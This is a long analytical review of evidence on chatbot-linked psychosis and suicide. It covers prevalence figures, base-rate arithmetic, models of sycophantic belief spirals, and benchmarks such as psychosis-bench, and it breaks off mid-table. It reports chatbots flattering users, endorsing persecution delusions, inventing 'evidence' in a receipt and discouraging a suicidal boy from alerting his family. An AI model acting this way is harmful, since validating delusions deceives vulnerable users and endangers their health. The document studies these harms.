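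OpenAI, which can observe its users directly, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues calculated that this came to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users the company then reported. They note that nobody outside OpenAI has checked its figures, and that the 0.07 per cent figure does not distinguish people whose delusions are related to AI from people with any other psychosis.

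Many of the people OpenAI counted may not be ill. The company explains that even a highly accurate system for detecting something very rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 100 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. A system that detected 90 of them but wrongly flagged 600 other users would report 690, or about 0.07 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of those would be mistakes, although the system had misjudged only about one healthy user in 1,700. The system can also miss people, since someone with delusions may not mention them to ChatGPT.

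The figure would not be surprising even if everyone flagged were ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 0.3 per cent of people have schizophrenia, and many others have bipolar disorder. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would therefore have psychosis or mania every week, whether or not the service had made any of them worse.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. In some of these, Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or claims to a special spiritual identity, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs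 that the user was severely vulnerable.

The researchers measured the potential for harm because they usually could not see what a user believed or did afterwards. They did find some users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and had then acted on them. But a distorted belief is not necessarily a delusion. A rate per conversation is also hard to convert into a rate per person, because someone in a crisis may have dozens of conversations while another user asks one question a month.

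### Why the figures cannot be compared

| Source | Population | Period | What counted as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients at one US medical centre | About 40 months | Psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | 0.013% |
| Østergaard's group | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | About 33 months | Any psychiatric harm that chatbot use may have caused | 0.07% |
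| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | People close to the blog's readers | About a year | Signs of AI psychosis that an acquaintance noticed | 0.01% |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | The same people | About a year | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | 0.001% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | One week | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whatever the cause | 0.15% |
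| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations | Not a rate over time | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | Under 0.1% |

In the table, 0.07 per cent appears for both the Danish patients and ChatGPT's users, but the match is a coincidence. The Danish patients were already receiving psychiatric care, and the researchers suspected a chatbot had harmed them. OpenAI counted people in the general public who showed possible signs of illness, and did not ask whether ChatGPT had contributed.

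The share of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from the weekly 0.07 per cent, if the same people show them every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if different people do each week. OpenAI's weekly share is five times as high as the estimate by Bergson and colleagues, who mistakenly write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI also reported such signs in 0.01 per cent of messages, which is closer to their estimate but is not a share of people.

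To answer the question of cause, researchers need to estimate how many more people become psychotic or die by suicide than would have done so without chatbots, which none of these figures measures. They first need to know how many cases to expect if chatbots had no effect.

### How many cases would coincidence produce?

A meta-analysis by Jongsma and colleagues, published in 2019 before chatbots of this kind were in wide use, combined studies from many countries and found about 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people each year. Suicide causes about 9 deaths per 100,000 people each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If they fall ill and die at these average rates, and chatbots have no effect at all, then each year:

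- 1.2 billion × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = about 319,000 users will become psychotic for the first time
- 1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 = about 108,000 users will die by suicide

These numbers are rough. Chatbot users are younger than the general population, and first episodes are most common in young adults, so the true number of first episodes may be higher. But some people at high risk are too poor or too ill to use a chatbot, which would lower the number.

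Most of these people will have used ChatGPT shortly before they fell ill or died, because they use it every week. Many will have left long conversations behind. If 1 per cent of users, or 12 million people, talked to a chatbot for hours a day, about 3,200 of them would have a first episode of psychosis each year at ordinary rates, and about 1,080 would die by suicide. That is about nine first episodes and three suicides a day among people with long chat histories. Coincidence could therefore produce many more cases than newspapers, case reports and lawsuits have described so far.

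The same calculation weakens Alexander's strict estimate. Among the 623,400 people in his survey, about 166 would have a first episode of psychosis in an ordinary year. His respondents described six people with no known risk factor who became psychotic while using a chatbot. If only a small share of the 166 had been heavy chatbot users, there would have been six such cases even if chatbots caused none of them.

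But coincidence could explain the number of cases without explaining each one. It cannot explain why a chatbot told a manic man that he might be a prototype for what comes next, or discouraged a suicidal boy from letting his family find a sign of his plans. Those messages are evidence about those particular cases, whatever the base rate. The calculation does show that a growing number of reports cannot by itself prove that chatbots are making people ill.

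The large totals also mean that a serious effect could go unnoticed. The table shows how many extra cases there would be each year if chatbots raised the risk for all 1.2 billion users by a small percentage.

| Increase in risk | Additional first episodes of psychosis | Additional suicides |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,200 | 1,080 |
| 5% | 16,000 | 5,400 |
| 10% | 32,000 | 10,800 |

A 10 per cent increase would raise the number of first episodes from 319,000 to 351,000 a year. That is within the meta-analysis's margin of error, which runs from 22.0 to 31.7 cases per 100,000 people, or 264,000 to 380,000 cases. Chatbots could therefore be causing tens of thousands of psychotic episodes a year without the total looking unusual. Alexander's strict rate would amount to 12,000 cases a year among 1.2 billion people. If chatbots had caused all of them, the increase would be about 4 per cent.

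Harms and benefits can also cancel out in these totals. If chatbots caused 5,000 suicides a year and prevented 5,000 others, the total would not change, though different people would die.

### Which came first, the illness or the chatbot?

If heavy users turn out to be ill more often than other people, that could be because illness makes people use chatbots more (reverse causation). Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. She offered this as a reason why chatbots might harm them, but it also means that many people would turn to a chatbot because they were becoming psychotic, even if the chatbot then did them no harm.

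An online survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, conducted in July 2025, shows how much this could distort a comparison. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports that 241 of the 846 participants who had used a chatbot or similar AI tool scored high enough on a standard questionnaire to count as being at elevated risk of psychosis. The questionnaire covered unusual experiences, such as hearing or believing strange things, and how distressing these were. Most people with such scores never become psychotic, and only a clinician can judge whether someone is really at high risk.

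People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but they used it more often, with 22.0 per cent using it several times a day, compared with 9.9 per cent of the low-risk group. They were also about twice as likely to see it as a therapist (46.5 against 22.0 per cent). The groups did not clearly differ in how long they spent on each session.

Of the participants who used AI several times a day, 47 per cent were at elevated risk, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it less. Suppose that AI has no effect on psychosis, and that each year 1 in 100 people at elevated risk becomes psychotic and nobody else does. Then 47 in every 10,000 frequent users would become psychotic each year, compared with 26 in every 10,000 of the others. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that frequent use raised the risk by about 80 per cent.

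Researchers could compare only people with similar scores, but that would hide a real effect if frequent use had itself raised some people's scores. Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, so their survey can't show whether frequent use or high scores came first.

The survey also asked whether people had delusion-like experiences involving AI. In the elevated-risk group, 28.2 per cent agreed that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful, compared with 8.8 per cent of the low-risk group. For the statement that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them, the figures were 17.0 and 3.1 per cent. These answers suggest that vulnerable people often talk to chatbots about the same things that preoccupy them elsewhere. The answers are weaker evidence that AI gave people these ideas, because someone who already suspects others is likely to agree with suspicious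 statements on any subject. Some of the statements are also closer to political opinions than to symptoms. For example, even in the low-risk group, 14.7 per cent agreed that AI is basically a way for the powerful to try to control everyone else.

Morrin and colleagues report that the people described in accounts collected by the Human Line Project had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months and had had symptoms for a median of 4 months. This suggests that chatbot use usually came before the symptoms, although only a minority of the accounts gave either figure. But someone may use ChatGPT for work for eight months, begin to fall ill, and only then start talking to it all night. To rule out reverse causation, a researcher would need to know when the use became intense.

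Reverse causation affects OpenAI's estimates too. Someone who uses ChatGPT daily is counted among its users every week, while someone who uses it once a month has about a one-in-four chance of being counted in any given week. If people in a crisis use it more often than usual, they will make up a larger share of weekly users than of all account holders. Reverse causation affects hospital records differently, because doctors who see heavy chatbot use and psychosis together in a patient may conclude that the chatbot worsened the illness when the illness had increased the use. Even then, the chatbot's replies may have gone on to make the person worse.

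### Has psychosis or suicide become more common?

Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in psychiatric note entries that describe possible harm from chatbots. Østergaard thinks part of this increase reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes, according to Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*. He still fears that the problem is more common than most people think. Both could be true, since better recording would reveal cases that staff used to miss.

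Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose over that period, particularly after May 2025. Because users chose which conversations to rate, the rise could reflect a change in who was rating them. Users could also have come to trust AI with more personal matters. Users gave the potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so people who feel well served by a chatbot may not be good judges of whether it is harming them.

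Clinicians' impressions differ. The Vanderbilt researchers began their study because they were seeing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News. Torous, who practises in Boston, told Harvard that what he and his colleagues see in clinics and emergency departments "seems very different" from the news. These accounts could both be accurate. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, so one psychiatrist could see several while another saw none.

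Neither the Vanderbilt nor the Danish study examined whether psychosis as a whole had become more common. Official suicide totals, which are a crude check, show no obvious rise in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 49,000 suicides a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT went from its launch to hundreds of millions of users. This is evidence against a very large effect, but a small one would be hard to detect. A 1 per cent increase would be only about 490 deaths, and the total rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The totals also don't cover 2025, when many of the deaths in the lawsuits happened.

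A small rise in psychosis would be even harder to detect. At the average rate, a country of about six million people, such as Denmark, would have about 1,600 first episodes a year. By chance alone, that number would often be up to 80 higher or lower, or 5 per cent. Even if a national register recorded every new patient, chatbots could cause dozens of additional cases in a year without the total looking unusual.

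## How could a conversation make a false belief grow?

We cannot yet tell from population figures whether chatbots make people psychotic. A plausible explanation of how they could do so would also make the claim easier to believe, and researchers have proposed several. Some describe a loop in which the user and chatbot strengthen each other's statements. Others emphasise lost sleep or emotional dependence. Sceptics argue that the chatbot only reveals an illness that was already developing.

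### The feedback loop

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has seen the same grey car outside her house twice this week, and wonders whether her employer is watching her. The chatbot replies that her concern makes sense and that companies sometimes hire investigators. She takes this as a second opinion, and the next evening she writes that her employer is having her followed. A language model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its next reply builds on what she now states as fact, and may suggest what the employer wants. She finds the explanation convincing and returns with a more detailed account of the surveillance.

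Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this process "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*. They simulated 300 short conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an employee worried about an event at work and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's. But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot copy to adopt various personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation shows that this amplification can occur in text, but not that it changes what a person believes.

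Agreement is only one part of the loop. Augustin and colleagues distinguish it from two other tendencies of chatbots, copying the user's wording and building new material from the user's history and ideas. When Stein-Erik Soelberg asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, it reportedly claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. This reply went beyond agreeing that the receipt was suspicious and gave him new "evidence". A chatbot can also go on elaborating for as long as the user wants, whereas a friend would eventually tire of the subject.

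*The Dynamics of Delusion* estimated the strength of each part of the loop in the chat logs of 19 people. A delusional message from the user sharply raised the odds of a delusional reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's delusional messages had a weaker immediate effect on the user, but that effect took nearly twice as long to fade. The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence raised the odds of delusional content at least sevenfold in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages.

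Sycophancy may therefore be only part of the problem. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier replies can keep repeating a mistake after the user has stopped insisting on it. But a long role-play, or any topic that lasts dozens of messages, could produce a similar statistical pattern.

### When agreement looks like evidence

A second opinion is useful only if it might have differed from the first. In this example, which uses invented numbers, someone thinks the odds that they have made a great discovery are 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent. A chatbot then tells them ten times that they have made one. The table shows how confident they should be afterwards, depending on what they assume about the chatbot.

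| What the person assumes about the replies | Effect on the odds | Odds after ten replies | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is a fresh judgement, twice as likely if the idea is right | Each reply doubles them | 1,024 to 100 | 91% |
| All ten repeat a single judgement of that kind | The first reply doubles them, and the rest add nothing | 2 to 100 | 2% |
| The source agrees with every right idea and nine in ten wrong ones | Each reply raises them by a ninth | 2.9 to 100 | 3% |
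| The source always agrees | None | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The replies are the same in every row, but a chatbot's agreement is not evidence for a belief if it would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, however often it repeats itself. The example also suggests why some people are more at risk. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Someone who took each reply to triple the odds that the belief is true would be 99.8 per cent sure after ten replies.

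In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that if a chatbot chooses examples to fit a user's theory, and the user treats them as a fair sample of the world, the user becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. This can happen even if the user isn't biased or careless.

An experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then gave them two more sequences that obeyed the rule. In one group, the chatbot chose sequences that confirmed the participant's guess. If someone guessed that the numbers rise by two, it might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Among participants who received random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with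 8.4 per cent of those with the confirming chatbot and 5.9 per cent of those with an unmodified GPT-5.1. Participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the unmodified chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random numbers.

The chatbots in this experiment could mislead people without saying anything false. But the task was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may defend a belief about their own lives more stubbornly, or check it more carefully.

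### A rational user who becomes certain of a falsehood

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a formal model of a much longer conversation. It concerns a question with two possible answers, H = 0 and H = 1, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous or safe. The true answer is H = 1, and the user starts out 50 per cent sure of each. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

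1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so with a probability of 70 per cent.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a probability of 3/5 of favouring the true answer and 2/5 of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it is impartial, and truthfully reports one piece at random.
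4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

The value of π ranges from 0, for a chatbot that never flatters, to 1, for one that always does. Chandra and colleagues cite tests of leading models that give a very rough estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for π. They define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π.

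Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false answer by 1.5, so a catastrophic spiral requires 12 more replies favouring the false answer than the true one. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations. The rate is clearly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reaches about half of all conversations at π = 1. At that point the replies contain no information about the world, so which answer the user becomes sure of depends on chance.

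The researchers also simulated a "hallucinating" chatbot, which sometimes made random claims regardless of what the user thought. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas sycophantic errors push the user further toward what they already believe.

The model also shows how a user gets stuck in a false belief. Once she is nearly certain of the false answer, she states it almost every time. Impartial replies still contradict her 60 per cent of the time. But if more than one reply in six is sycophantic, most replies will support her, and she will tend to become even more certain.

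### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two possible remedies. The first was a chatbot that can report only true evidence but can choose which evidence to report. When it flatters a user who believes the false answer, it can support her with a true fact 64 per cent of the time, which is how often at least one of its two pieces of evidence favours that answer. More than five replies in twelve must now be sycophantic before most replies support a user who is nearly certain of the false answer. Spirals were therefore less common than with a chatbot that could lie, but they still became more frequent as π rose.

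The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She started with no idea how sycophantic it was, so she had to estimate π as well as the answer. These users had far fewer spirals, though still more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to discount it. When the two remedies were combined, users found the sycophancy harder to detect because the chatbot said only true things, and spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot at every π from 0.2 upwards.

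These remaining rates are small, and probability theory limits how large they can be. If a perfect reasoner's assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, she will be wrong in at most about 1 per cent of the cases where she is 99 per cent sure. The paper's title is accurate but easy to misread, because the frequent spirals in the model happen to users who reason perfectly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

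*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which flattery pushes people further towards their existing view only if they get more of it than they expect. Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, so real people may be more like the naive user than the informed one. Even suspecting flattery may not be enough to protect them. According to Chandra and colleagues, both Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

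### What the model leaves out

In the model, the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence, so the model cannot show how much a sceptical friend would protect her. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds outside sources to the model and finds that strong enough evidence from them can reverse the false belief. Brooks's consultation of Gemini fits this finding well.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) think isolation may affect a person's sense of reality as well as particular beliefs. Other people have their own views of the world, and their disagreement keeps a person's sense of reality close to everyone else's. A chatbot has no view of its own, but talking to it can feel like sharing a world with someone. Nielsen and Osler suggest that a user could gradually lose touch with shared reality while still feeling in touch with it, which they call "existential drift".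 This plausibly describes what some families report, but it would be hard to measure.

The model also treats every source as equally impressive. Alexander suggests in his Astral Codex Ten essay that some people hear praise from a computer differently from praise from a drinking companion, because they think AI is perfectly rational. Others believe the chatbot is conscious, a theme in 47 of the 102 accounts of delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's belief in a chatbot's intelligence was a better predictor of how far it changed their minds than their belief in its consciousness. If this applies more widely, a chatbot's apparent authority matters more for persuasion than the belief that it is conscious, though that belief may matter more for keeping people in the conversation.

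Finally, the user in the model never becomes delusional in the clinical sense, because enough contrary evidence will always change her mind, however certain she is. The model explains how a healthy person could make a serious mistake, as Brooks appears to have done. To explain psychosis, it would have to include something that stops the person from responding to evidence.

### Lost sleep and mania

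Lost sleep could be that missing factor. Most people who sleep badly one night are more tired the next. Alexander suggests that people prone to bipolar disorder can instead become less tired after a few short nights, such as before a work deadline, until they cannot sleep at all. On this account, sleeplessness is both a cause and an effect of mania.

He thinks delusions may work the same way in some people. A man who believes he has made a historic discovery becomes too excited to sleep. Lack of sleep muddles his thinking, which makes the delusion grow, and that excites him further. On this account, the chatbot only has to make him slightly more eccentric. If he is predisposed, the cycle can then develop into a full manic episode without further help from the chatbot.

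The evidence that lost sleep can trigger mania is reasonable but incomplete. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a review, reports that sleep disturbance was the most consistent early sign of mania across 17 studies, affecting a median of 77 per cent of patients. The same pattern would appear if mania were causing the sleeplessness. The best-known study to follow patients over time found that lost sleep predicted depressive symptoms over the next six months, but not mania. However, *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?* describes previously healthy people who became manic after several days of very little sleep and recovered soon after sleeping normally.

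Experiments on healthy people provide firmer evidence, though of milder effects. In *Disrupting Sleep*, Reeve, Emsley and colleagues (2017) limited 68 volunteers to four hours' sleep a night for three nights, and compared the results with a week in which the same people slept normally. According to *Sleep and schizophrenia*, experiments of this kind have increased hallucination-like experiences. This one also increased paranoia and disorganised thinking, but did not clearly increase grandiosity. The increases seemed to come mainly from worry and low mood.

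The last result matters because grandiose delusions are the most common kind in the accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed. A few nights of short sleep can make an ordinary person more suspicious, but they don't obviously make anyone feel chosen to save the world. That feeling would have to come from something else, such as mania or the chatbot's praise.

Sleep loss came up in only 16 per cent of the accounts, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because the form for relatives had no question about sleep and people may not have thought to mention it. In *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis*, an interview study, every patient described losing more and more sleep before the first episode. These patients had no particular connection with chatbots, so the study also shows how difficult it is to tell a chatbot's contribution from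 the usual course of the illness.

### Dependence and attachment

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) compares intensive chatbot use to a behavioural addiction, such as gambling or gaming disorder. In these conditions, an activity comes to dominate a person's life and takes up more and more time. The person loses control over it, feels distress without it, and neglects work or relationships. A chatbot is always available and responds at once, without the friction of a human relationship. For someone who is lonely or anxious around people, each conversation brings relief and makes the next more likely.

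They illustrate this with a 30-year-old software developer who had no psychiatric history. She was unhappy in her marriage, caring for a toddler who was often ill, and under pressure to return to a demanding job. Over about a year, she increased her use of a chatbot for emotional support to several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies began to seem uncannily like what she wished her husband would say. She concluded that he was secretly writing them, and later that the chatbot knew what she was thinking before she typed it. With antipsychotic medication, restored sleep, therapy and less chatbot use, her symptoms faded over several weeks.

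Her case differs from the feedback loop because the chatbot is not reported to have ever agreed that her husband was writing the messages. The delusion seems to have grown from how well the replies suited her, not from any claim in them. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that psychosis can blur a person's sense of which thoughts are their own. A chatbot that reflects a user's wishes in fluent prose might be especially unsettling to someone in that state, even if it never endorses a false belief.

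Addiction explains why people spend hours with a chatbot better than it explains why they become deluded. Many people gamble or play games compulsively without becoming psychotic, so dependence on a chatbot would need to cause delusions through something else, such as lost sleep or less contact with people who might have disagreed. Loneliness may also come before the dependence. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, but the most isolated participants accounted for much of the link. In the accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed, companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, but at 20 per cent it was only slightly ahead of creativity or leisure.

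### Does the chatbot only reveal an illness?

Nielsen and Osler argue that much of what people call AI psychosis is a familiar kind of delusion with new content. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. In 1810 a doctor published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In the early 2000s psychiatrists described a patient who felt that he was a webcam. On this view, a person who is becoming psychotic in the 2020s will naturally have delusions about AI.

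Such a person may also seek out a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first episode of psychosis often type their delusional ideas into search engines, and they can use a chatbot the same way. If someone is hospitalized after long conversations with a chatbot, the chat log may therefore record an illness that would have developed anyway.

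This explanation is probably right for many cases. It fits the 19-year-old who was already in treatment when his chatbot use increased, and the second episode of the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother, which developed largely without the chatbot's encouragement. It also accounts well for the content of delusions. The stronger claim that the chatbot's replies make no difference is harder to defend. The apparent two-way influence in the 19 chat logs counts against it, though not conclusively. Brooks's case also counts against it, because there is little sign that he had an illness for the conversation to reveal.

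Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could induce psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, doctors would probably be seeing many more cases. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because thousands of extra cases a year could go unnoticed among the normal total. They compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", which they consider a caricature of how mental illness arises. But losing a job may well help bring on psychosis, even though no psychiatrist would diagnose "job loss psychosis". Nielsen and Osler accept that chatbots may aggravate existing problems, so they disagree with their opponents less than the comparison suggests.

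Their most useful suggestion is that many of the cases in the press resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly, often without an obvious trigger, and clear up within days or weeks. If that diagnosis is right, many patients would recover soon after giving up the chatbot even if it had done nothing to make them ill.

### Who would fall ill, and who would recover?

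The four accounts are compatible, and more than one may apply to the same person. On its own, however, each makes a different prediction.

| Account | Who would fall ill | What would happen when the conversations stop |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | People who trust the chatbot and have nobody else to check their ideas with, including some with no mental illness | The belief would stop growing, and fade once the person met good contrary evidence |
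| Sleep and mania | Mainly people prone to bipolar disorder, after several short nights | Little would change until sleep returned, and an established mania might need medication |
| Dependence and attachment | Lonely or anxious people whose use had steadily increased | Distress and an urge to return would come first, with a risk of relapse if the loneliness remained |
| Illness already under way | The people who would have fallen ill without chatbots | The illness would follow its usual course, with or without the chatbot |

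Brooks, who quickly dropped his theory after an honest assessment, fits the first row. The British man who became manic after taking drugs fits the second, because he was still mildly manic weeks after the hospital restricted his use of ChatGPT. The software developer could fit any row, because several things changed at once.

Larger collections of cases don't yet help us choose between these explanations. Of the 185 people in the study by Morrin and colleagues, 8 had reportedly recovered and 30 still had symptoms, but most accounts mentioned neither. A more informative study would record the order in which people stopped using the chatbot, slept normally, started medication and lost their delusions.

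### Which parts apply to suicidal thinking?

The feedback loop applies most directly when despair rests on a belief, such as "My family would be better off without me." A chatbot that agrees can make the belief seem better supported than it is. Chandra and colleagues point to co-rumination, in which teenage friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. A good counsellor acknowledges how a person feels without confirming that the situation is hopeless, but a sycophantic chatbot can do both.

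A suicidal person is often torn between wanting to die and wanting to live. In the Bayesian model, a sycophantic chatbot strengthens whichever opinion the user has just stated. By the same logic, a chatbot could strengthen a person's reasons for living in one conversation and their hopelessness in another, depending on what they wrote first. This could be one reason some users say a chatbot saved them while some families blame one for a death.

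Dependence and isolation are relevant to suicidal thoughts too. Someone who confides only in a chatbot gives nobody else a chance to notice the danger. The loop between sleeplessness and mania is less relevant, except in people whose suicidal thoughts are part of bipolar disorder or psychosis. The model also doesn't account for impulse. It describes a belief that grows over up to 100 rounds, but a person in crisis may act within minutes, and a single reply at that moment could matter more than all the earlier ones.

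## What happens in controlled tests?

In an experiment, researchers can change a chatbot's replies, or the conversation leading up to them, and keep everything else the same. This lets them see how a conversation would have gone if the chatbot had replied differently, which a chat log can't show. Some experiments test how chatbots respond to simulated users who are losing touch with reality. Others ask volunteers, who are mostly well, to talk to a chatbot, then measure its effect on their mood, beliefs or attachment to it.

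### Building a simulated patient

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a test whose scoring system later researchers have reused. A clinician wrote 16 conversations, two versions each of eight stories. Each conversation has 12 user messages and moves through four stages. At first the user is lonely, curious or anxious. The user then begins to see hidden connections and asks the chatbot to confirm them. In the third stage the belief hardens and the user pulls away from other people. Finally, the user proposes to act on the belief and asks for help doing so. In one version of each story the user states the delusion and the plan openly, and in the other the user hides them behind requests that look harmless.

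The chatbot replies to each message in turn, and another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scores the replies. A reply scores 0 for delusion confirmation if it challenges the delusion, 1 if it continues the conversation without taking a side, and 2 if it agrees with the delusion or adds to it. A similar score measures how far the chatbot helps with a harmful plan. GPT-4o-mini also records whether each reply in the last two stages suggests professional or social support.

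Eight models averaged 0.91 for delusion confirmation, which Au Yeung and colleagues describe as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. That average and the standard deviation of 0.88 imply that about 44 per cent of replies scored 0, meaning the chatbot challenged the delusion, and about 35 per cent scored 2, meaning it endorsed the delusion. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbots never suggested any support. They did worse when the user hid the delusion than when the user stated it openly.

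The user's messages in psychosis-bench are fixed in advance, so every model gets the same messages, but the user cannot react to a good answer. Other researchers have an AI model play the user, which lets the user respond to what the chatbot writes but makes each conversation different. *AI induced psychosis* (Hua, 2025) describes an early example, Spiral-Bench, in which the model Kimi K2 plays an over-eager "seeker" who eventually rants about delusional beliefs.

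### One model, two verdicts

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* used a slower script. In November and December 2025, researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The imaginary user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moves gradually from odd experiences to psychotic ideas that involve the AI. Four psychology students rated whether each reply took the messages at face value or recognised a possible mental health problem.

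The researchers found four patterns:

- **Early alarm.** Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised a problem on day 3 and immediately advised the user to stop talking to it, which the researchers consider premature.
- **Recognition without stepping back.** The two versions of GPT-5.1 first recognised a problem on days 7 and 14. They offered themselves as a source of support and never advised the user to take a break from them.
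- **Late recognition.** Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised nothing until day 21 or later, and some of them then wavered.
- **Joining in.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 engaged with the delusion for the whole month without ever recognising it.

Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the problem on day 5 and advised the user to step away on 23 of the 30 days, while Sonnet 4.5 recognised it on day 6 and gave that advice on 24 days.

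Claude Sonnet 4's place in the last group is surprising, because it had the best score of all eight models on every measure in psychosis-bench. But the two tests measure different things, since a chatbot can avoid endorsing a delusion without suggesting that the user may be ill. The 30-day script also builds up more slowly, and each model was tested on it only once. A good result on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in general.

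Early recognition is not always better, either. If every user in a test is deteriorating, a chatbot can score well by treating everyone as possibly ill. Few real users are becoming psychotic, so such a chatbot would mostly alarm healthy people, just as OpenAI's detection system can flag more healthy users than ill ones.

### Do chatbots get worse as a conversation lengthens?

Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks, so a test of 12 or 30 messages may miss the worst replies. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length. A researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave five other models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, with GPT-5's replies presented as their own. Each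 model answered the same test messages, in which Lee proposed, for example, to stop his medication or cut off his family.

Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as endorsing the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as expressing concern. The raters did not know which model had written which reply.

| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score | Effect of a longer history |
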